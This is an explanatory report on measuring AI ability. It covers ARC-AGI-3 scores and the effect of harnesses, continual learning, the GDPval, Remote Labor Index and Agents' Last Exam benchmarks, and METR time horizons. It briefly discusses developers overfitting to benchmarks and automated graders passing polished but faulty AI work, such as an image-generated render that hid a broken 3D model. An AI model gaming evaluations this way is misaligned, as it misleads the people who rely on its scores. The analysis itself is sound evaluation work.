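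*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score measures efficiency only in moves, so a system may reason for as long as it likes between them. Comparing AI systems with people by cost gives quite a different result. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize puts its payments to human testers at about $13 per game attempted. The score also doesn't account for anything a player learned before the test, whether in childhood or from the internet.

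### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% in the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two slightly later models to find out why they did so badly. The models often identified what a key did but not why it mattered. They also mistook the games for ones from their training, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

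In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while playing on the mistaken theory that its clicks teleported a character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus kept its theory, now with more confidence, and never recovered. A tester who looked only at the first level would have concluded that it had learned the game.

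Scores then rose quickly. The table shows each result on private games and the harness used. The standard harness is the same for every model, while an adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer provides.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
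| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% (probably) |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two uncertain entries come from ARC Prize's results page, which lists one score per model without the harness used. The page's scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores that Faisal reports, so the two uncertain entries are probably adapter scores too.

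The jump in July came at least partly from how Opus 5 worked through the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, and that it turned the games into algebra, writing its own equations for reflections. In September, Astra went further by inventing a compact shorthand for each game that recorded where things were, how they interacted and which moves should come next.

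With OpenAI's adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. ARC Prize found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works, so most of the difficulty had been in working that out.

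The systems are playing these private games for the first time, so their results are much better evidence of learning than a high exam mark. But they do not rule out the data problem from the earlier benchmarks. A developer could build thousands of games in the same style and train on them, which the launch paper treats as a form of overfitting that the official scores should exclude as far as possible. Readers cannot tell from a score whether this happened. It would be reassuring if the same models also learned quickly in a format that no one had published in advance.

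### The model or the whole system

GPT-6.2 scores 70.3% in one harness and 100% in the other, so anyone who cites a score has to decide what they are testing. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discusses a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had the adapter and Sol did not, so the comparison exaggerated the model's improvement. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

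OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again on each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's products do neither.

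ARC Prize replied that a single setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also had good reason to distrust harnesses in general. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such a harness contains its designers' ideas about how to play, and that a high score with one measures the designers' intelligence as well as the model's.

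The competition results support that worry. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on a fairly small open model, without internet access. The agent tests ideas about a game in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable code to files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running on one graphics processor for nine hours. The commercial models were tested on different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result is impressive for such modest equipment. Frieder attributes it to many design and training choices working together, and a person made those choices with these benchmarks in mind.

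The objection to the Duke harness does not apply to OpenAI's adapter, which contains only the memory features of the company's ordinary products and no advice about games.

The conditions of the human test also favour the adapter. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Someone who forgot their thoughts after each move and had only short notes to go on would probably play very badly, and their score would not be a good measure of how fast they learn. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra had a scratch pad and could write programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. This shows what Astra can do with tools, but the human baseline is no longer a fair comparison, because the people tested had no scratch pad and could not write programs during the test.

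So the adapter scores are better evidence of whether these systems learn small games as efficiently as people. A judge should test the whole system that people will use, as long as nobody built any part of it for the test. The standard harness is still useful for the narrower question of how well a model can manage with only its own notes. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by about 11 points on the standard harness, although GPT-6.2 is slightly ahead when both have adapters. Adapters shrink the gap between the best and worst of the four models with both scores from 31 points to less than three, so much of the apparent difference in learning ability was probably a difference in note-taking.

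### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not call Astra's result AGI, and had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal that the player can reach and recognise.

Work is rarely as predictable as a deterministic game. A new bookkeeper may do the same thing two months running and get a complaint only the second time, because the client has hired a stricter accountant. She may never learn whether her way of sorting expenses was the best one, since bookkeeping has no clear win as a game does. Learning deterministic games efficiently shows that a system can form and test ideas about a stable world, but not that it can cope with noise, missing feedback or goals that people still disagree about.

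ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can invent new ideas. Building tests around whatever AI still does badly is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means each new version will start with low scores. A judge should not treat a low score on the newest test as proof that AGI is far away, especially after what happened to ARC-AGI-3 in six months.

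### Learning that lasts

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system has been put to use. ARC Prize applies the term to carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next, which Opus 4.7 could not do and Astra can. But these games take only minutes, and a system that plays them perfectly might still forget them all by the next day. Employers need learning that lasts for months.

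After six months at the accountancy firm that was considering Quill, the imaginary bookkeeping system that cannot store new memories, a trainee would know plenty of facts, such as which supplier always sends its invoices late. She would have learned procedures, including a few that contradict the manual. She would also work faster and sense that a figure was wrong before she could explain why. Her colleagues would have corrected her many times, and she would seldom repeat a mistake. Developers have three main substitutes for this kind of learning, and each covers a different part of it.

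Saved notes work well for facts and explicit rules. They are inexpensive, a manager can read and correct them, and a thousand copies of Quill can share them at once, which no group of trainees can do. But Quill has to recognise what is worth writing down and when to look it up later. It's also hard to write down skills that come from practice, such as a feel for suspicious figures.

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A long one lets a system work from the full record instead of a summary, which can come close to real learning within one project. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning, the model became much better at building on its earlier findings. But windows fill up, and OpenAI notes that a fuller one can slightly impair performance. Summarising the record makes room but may lose a detail that matters later.

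Retraining changes the model itself, so it can produce skills that can't be written down in notes. Some ARC competitors already do this on a tiny scale. Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training, in which a program adjusts its network on the examples in a single puzzle before answering. Each puzzle follows a different rule, so nothing has to carry over to the next. Retraining over months is much harder, because networks that train on new material tend to get worse at old material, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. There is also a commercial problem, since thousands of customers usually share one model and a firm would not want what the model learned about its clients' habits to be used in a rival's bookkeeping.

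Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this is the main gap. Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by having a student make one attempt, writing notes on what went wrong, and handing the notes to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No student learns to play, however good the notes are. Patel thinks people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context and learn from their mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar judgement when they gave a score of zero for long-term memory storage.

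Others think the gap is nearly closed, or will close without a new kind of learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that developers could make context windows long enough to hold roughly the number of words a person hears in a lifetime. The ARC results have since strengthened their case. In March the best models could barely learn a simple game, and by September one of them was learning more efficiently than the median person, with no change to its network during play. Memory features that already existed in OpenAI's products accounted for a large part of the improvement.

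The disagreement is over how much of what people learn at work can be written down. Nearly all of bookkeeping may be, so a system with good notes could be as useful as a trainee who remembers. Probably much less of what a surgeon or a negotiator learns can be. Patel's saxophone example is slightly unfair because playing is a physical skill, but taste in writing and judgement about people are also hard to write down. Success at games that take minutes is weak evidence that a system can learn either.

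None of the ARC benchmarks measures improvement over months, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of several faculties, including learning. The accountancy firm could run a reasonable trial itself. For 60 working days, one copy of Quill would keep its notes, another would start afresh every morning, and a human trainee would do the same accounts. A manager would correct all three on the same point in the first week and change one of the firm's rules in the fifth.

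At the end, the firm could compare how far each one's error rate fell, whether the early mistake came back and how long each kept using the old rule. The fresh copy is the important control, because if it does as well on day 60 as the copy with notes, Quill has learned nothing from the job, however competent it was on the first day.

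## Testing professional work across occupations

The accountancy firm can run its own trial because it needs only one kind of work done. Testing a claim of expert-level help across many fields takes a much larger trial. Three teams have built such tests from work that professionals had already done, and one model's scores on them differ surprisingly widely. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the first half of 2026, matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval, fully passed 26.6% of those in Agents' Last Exam, and did acceptable work on only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

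### Preferred to a professional's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own test, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, the researchers chose about five occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, concierges and private detectives, and together earn about $3 trillion a year.

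People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request and the professional's finished version, and about two-thirds also include reference files. In one example, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii needs a manual that shows colleagues how to book the club's accommodation. The system gets one document listing the steps and another containing the screenshots, and has to produce the manual as a PDF.

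For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation then compare unlabeled work from the AI and the human, and say which is better or call it a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The blinding isn't perfect, because OpenAI's models tended to use a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The best of the seven models in the original paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Because OpenAI made the test, a competitor's first place is mild evidence that the test doesn't favor OpenAI's own models. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, *GDPval*, reported a top figure of about 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* then reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September do not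 include GDPval.

The 84.9% figure is the share of comparisons the system won or tied, each against one professional's attempt. It does not show that the system is better than 85% of professionals, which would be close to the Expert level in "Levels of AGI". If all those professionals were average, a system that was always slightly better than average could win every time and still be far below the 90th percentile. Counting ties also raises the system's score. If two equally good lawyers competed and the judges called 20% of the comparisons ties, each lawyer would "win or tie" 60%.

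The win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more professionals to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so this comes to no more than about two catastrophic results per hundred tasks, a rate a hospital could not accept from a doctor even if the rest of the work was excellent.

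Somebody therefore has to check the work. The professionals needed 404 minutes for an average task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review its output, and had to do the whole task by hand when the output wasn't good enough. Including the time for review and rework, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. The same formula gives about 2.3 times at GPT-5.5's win rate, if reviewing takes as long as before.

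### Accepted by a client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures whether an AI can do a whole freelance job. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and paid them for samples of past jobs. They added some digital work from elsewhere and ended up with 240 projects, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

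The AI receives the brief and the input files and has to deliver everything the professional delivered. In one project, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only input file is a recording of the voiceover. The AI has to invent the scenes, draw and animate them, and match them to the voiceover.

Three people then compare the result with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

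Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because almost everything failed, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. More usefully, the researchers audited every AI deliverable that the judges had passed.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. Manus would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%, so the jobs it completed were cheaper than average. Some failures were basic, such as an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, or a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Nearly 18% of deliverables had corrupted files.

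About eight months later, the best rate was roughly six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Other accounts of the same result, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The better figure is 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. The Center's other two results also correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240 (20 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5). The higher figure probably comes from an earlier, incomplete count, since 35 of 218 projects or 37 of 230 would give 16.1%.

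The difference between 15.8% and 16.1% is tiny compared with the sampling error. If the 240 projects were a random sample of freelance work, the standard error would be:

√(0.158 × 0.842 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 11% to 20%. With only 218 projects, it would be 11% to 21%. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is convincingly large, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is five projects, which could easily be luck. The calculation assumes that the judges were always right and that the projects represent freelance work in general, so the real uncertainty is larger.

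Some of the improvement since October comes from the harness. For the July results, the Center gave each agent more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The older models were not tested with the same setup, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects changes in both the models and the harness, and it does not show how much came from the models alone.

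Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's best model, and the best systems of late 2026 would probably score higher. But the standard is demanding. The Center shows Fable 5's work on three projects and would not expect a client to accept any of them. One is a redesigned engagement ring that looks good except for the crude prongs holding the stone.

### When software does the judging

Paying people to inspect every deliverable is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried building an AI agent to do the judging. The agent inspected both versions in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the agent's strictness on four older systems until its pass rate roughly matched the 3.3% from human judges, then ran it on two newer models.

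| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a higher rate than human judges gave Fable 5, the actual leader.

In one project, for example, a client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture that software calculates from a 3D model, so a designer can move the sink in the model and render the room again. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen, untextured block. A judge has to open the model and inspect its geometry to catch this. AI agents are still poor at operating the software needed to do that, so an AI judge tends to miss the faults that an AI worker leaves.

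The older systems were a poor guide because so much of their work was obviously bad. Newer models produce work that looks finished, so a grader that judges by appearance will pass more of it.

OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. But agreement on single cases is a poor guide to the accuracy of the total, which depends on whether the mistakes lean one way. In the Center's trial, the automated judge passed 17.9% of 240 projects, or 43, while the human judges passed 15. If its 43 were those 15 plus 28 that the humans failed, it agreed with them on 88% of the projects and still nearly tripled the pass rate.

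The Center's judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could reasonably use a similar one to check whether this week's version is better than last week's. But the developer couldn't use it to determine whether a system has reached a pass mark. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider their grader a full substitute for experts either.

### Finished in full

Agents' Last Exam also uses no human judges, but it grades mostly with fixed scripts instead of an AI's opinion. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 experts for projects that had taken them days or weeks. They turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 subfields, from finance and law to brain imaging and the design of plastic moulds. About 150 tasks were public at launch, and the organisers plan to replace them regularly so that developers can't train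 on them for long.

The agent works on a remote computer with the input files and professional software already on it. In the original runs, it had up to five hours per task. The agent saves its work in a folder, and a script compares it with the expert's version, which the agent never sees. Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet to score above zero. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, even if the finished part would have had perfect dimensions. For some pictures and videos, the script uses a language model, but only to answer narrow yes-or-no questions.

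This makes the grading consistent, but it excludes work that a script can't check. For example, Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original. Taste therefore counts for much less here than in the Remote Labor Index. The test also favours checkable work, where AI tends to advance fastest.

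The results include a pass rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completed in full, and a score, which is the average mark with partial credit. *Agents' Last Exam*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the test, lists a pass rate of 34.2% and a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on the test's first version. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the score, which readers could easily mistake for the share of tasks Astra completed.

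The tasks Astra passed contributed 34.2 points to its score. The other 25.1 points came from the 65.8% of tasks it did not pass, so it earned an average of about 38% of the marks on those tasks (25.1 ÷ 65.8). Whether partly correct work is useful depends on the task. A tax return that is 38% right may take longer to fix than to redo, but an architect could probably use 38% of a set of drawings.

The hardest tier has 38 tasks. In Sun and colleagues' paper, the average pass rate on this tier was below 1%, and the best systems passed one task each. Scores have since risen, and Snorkel AI's final leaderboard for the same version shows Claude Opus 5.5 passing six tasks and Astra four. Each additional task passed adds 2.6 percentage points, so the order of the top systems on this tier is very weak evidence of which is better.

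A revised version with 122 public tasks has since replaced the first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it with a pass rate of 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and the Chinese model Qwen 4 at 46.7%. None of these gaps is larger than the value of a single task. Subtracting old scores from new ones doesn't measure progress, because the same model can score differently on the two versions. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the original GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% of the revised set, eight points more than on the old one.

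The models differ far more in cost than in pass rate. On the first version, Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the tasks, and the full run cost about $1,340. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna passed 25% for $21.

### Why one model gets three such different results

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Group led by UC Berkeley |
| Material | 1,320 tasks, 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 1,490 tasks, 55 subfields |
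| Judges | Professionals, blind | Three people per project | Mostly scripts |
| To succeed | Win or tie against a professional | Match the professional and satisfy a client | Meet every requirement |
| Best result at first | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Latest best result | 84.9% | 15.8% | 47.5% (revised version) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% | 26.6% (first version) |

Part of the explanation is that GDPval's requests often say where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. The task of producing the concierge's manual comes with the steps and screenshots, and the tree-care advertisement task comes with a voice recording. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length by leaving out such details, GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. Much of a professional's skill lies in working out such context,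 and a test that supplies it doesn't measure that skill.

The tests also cover different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues characterise GDPval as tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, which language models are good at, though GDPval also contains some video and design work. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design, 3D modelling, animation and sound. An agent has to see or hear this kind of work to correct it, and the agents of 2025 were bad at this. Agents' Last Exam is in between, with a lot of data analysis and code but also plenty of specialised software. A graphical program is the main tool for a third of its public tasks, but agents often write a script instead of using the program.

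The tests also differ in the standard they apply. GDPval judges choose the better of two pieces of work, so an AI report with a mistake can win if the human's report is dull and has a mistake too. In the Remote Labor Index, a single missing part can make a project fail, because a client who ordered a floor plan, two layouts and a set of renders will not accept only some of them. Agents' Last Exam is at least as strict, since it gives full credit only when nothing is wrong.

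A preference test can be the stricter one, though. Much of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval was acceptable and would have satisfied an employer who only needed a usable memo. Unless the same judges assess the same deliverables by both standards, it is hard to say how much of the gap between 84.9% and 6.3% comes from the standard and how much from the work. Differences in the work probably explain most of the gap, because the systems' successes in the Remote Labor Index were concentrated in writing, code, images and audio.

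Even the ranking of models changes from one benchmark to another. Fable 5 did more than twice as well as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but on the first version of Agents' Last Exam it scored 25.7%, slightly below GPT-5.5's 26.6%. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may have served a weaker variant of Fable 5 during the Agents' Last Exam run, so that comparison is uncertain.

Longer jobs are not consistently harder for AI systems. In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks that take people under two hours and fell steadily after that, but in the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for the AI. These conflicting results complicate efforts to express ability as a time horizon.

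None of the three figures measures the share of jobs that AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a system could do a whole profession unaided. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, leaves out tutoring and project management because they involve talking to clients or working in a team. GDPval is the better guide for someone who wants drafts to check and correct, and the Remote Labor Index for someone who wants finished work from a brief.

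### Strong and weak occupations

An average across 44 occupations can hide poor performance in some of them. Suppose a system matched professionals on 95% of the tasks in 37 occupations and on 32% in the other seven. Its average would be 85%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's, but customers in those seven occupations would usually get work that fell short of a professional's.

Results vary by field. In GDPval's original results, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale, but every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. On Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 over several harnesses. Both models scored roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. These scores include partial credit, so the pass rates would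 be lower.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the order partly reflects training, because developers have given models far more practice with tools in fields close to programming. Their study of failures is consistent with this. In about three-quarters of its failures, Claude Opus 4.7 had misunderstood the problem or chosen a bad approach. It often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote an improvised script where an expert would have opened the usual software, a habit that would make a person a poor engineer even if the scripts were excellent.

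AI performance on freelance work is similarly uneven, and it does not match what people find difficult. In 2025, systems did well at separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, making logos and coding interactive charts. In July 2026, they still could not reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, although a skilled person can do either fairly quickly.

No model is best at everything. Among the seven models in the original GDPval paper, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on slides and page layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate and followed instructions more closely. Snorkel AI runs tests for particular fields. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads its legal test with 46.0%, and Grok 4.6 leads its finance test with 25.1%. Grok 4.7 leads in insurance underwriting with 30.5%, and Argon is not in the top three there. The tests differ in difficulty, so these scores do not show that AI is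 better at law than at finance. Because the leading model changes from field to field, a firm choosing a system should look at results for its own field.

Results for individual occupations are the least certain because they rest on so few tasks. The 220 GDPval tasks that professionals graded include only five for each occupation, and the revised Agents' Last Exam has two tasks in law and two in education. Even with GDPval's full 30 tasks per occupation, a system that succeeded on 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 94%. A law firm would learn more from a blind trial on 50 of its own old files, using the clients' original instructions.

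## Testing long tasks, reliability and whole jobs

A law firm that tries a system on 50 old files learns how often it succeeds on files like those. The firm may also want to know how large a task it can hand over before the system starts to fail. A time horizon is meant to measure this with a single number. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

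### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's January 2026 version, which has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. METR first times software engineers, who make about four attempts at a typical task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three engineers finish in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the task's length is 40 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's estimate instead.

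The model then attempts the same tasks, around eight times each in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The time the model takes doesn't count. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

- p is the model's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
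- α is higher for more capable models.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 80%. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β on the original tasks is roughly 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours would do this well:

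| Human working time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The model's success rate falls fairly slowly as tasks get longer. It fails at more than a third of one-hour tasks, which are well inside its horizon, but completes nearly a quarter of tasks that take a person all day.

A two-hour horizon means that a model can replace two hours of human labour half the time. People often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. One of the measure's main authors corrected this in a note from METR (2026), explaining that the model usually finishes much faster than a person.

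### The November 2026 results

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide that the estimate can barely distinguish one leading model from another.

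METR has since added much longer tasks, along with some that a program can't mark. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year, compared with doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach up to 27 hours. The best figure in March 2025 was about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

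Models are also improving at work that is hard to score, but they are much weaker at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are probably weaker at such work because developers can train them by trial and error on problems with a checkable answer, but nobody can quickly confirm that a new research direction was a good choice.

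The 27-hour figure therefore applies to software work that a program can mark. In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, METR found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps, the system has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is:

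0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. The chance of an error-free run falls to 50% after 69 steps at 99% accuracy, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains, the length of task a system can complete is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, so a system that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change a quiz score, but it could allow an assistant that handles short errands to take on a week's work.

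In practice, most mistakes don't ruin the result. An agent that runs its own code, for example, can see the error message and try again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the system. A fruitless search wastes a few seconds, but no one can take back the message. Asking a person to approve those two actions would have improved reliability more than making the other 96 more accurate.

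The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it treats a step as equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this on two open models with a task that a program can check step by step. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. A tester who measures 99% accuracy on ten-step tasks can't assume the same accuracy on 100-step tasks.

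### Why the 80% horizon is so short

In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant failure rate could explain METR's early results. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive material. If it has even odds on a one-hour task, it has a 25% chance on a two-hour task and 12.5% on a three-hour one. The 80% horizon would be a fixed share of the 50% horizon:

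log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 ≈ 0.32, or about a third

The actual 80% horizons are mostly shorter than that. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for two OpenAI models:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |

METR's original paper likewise found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. *BRIDGE* (2026) found a ratio of about a third, with an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes and a 50% horizon of about two hours. But it infers the length of tasks from how models perform on them instead of timing people, so its figures aren't really comparable with METR's.

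One explanation for the short 80% horizons is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because early decisions are the most likely to cause failure. Ord came to accept this explanation after other researchers fitted more flexible curves. Zhao shows that this conclusion does not follow, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose a model's failure rate stays constant during each task but differs between two kinds of task. Half the tasks suit the model, and it has a 50% chance of completing one that takes 10 hours. The other half don't, and it has a 50% chance of completing one that takes 30 minutes. On 20-minute tasks, it completes 98% of the first kind and 63% of the second, or about 80% overall. On 97-minute tasks, it completes 89% and 11%, or 50% overall. Its 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and both horizons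 are close to o3's, even though its failure rate never changes during a task.

Zhao proves a general version of this for METR's type of curve. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within each task could be constant, falling or rising, and trying each task once cannot show which, however many tasks are tested. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

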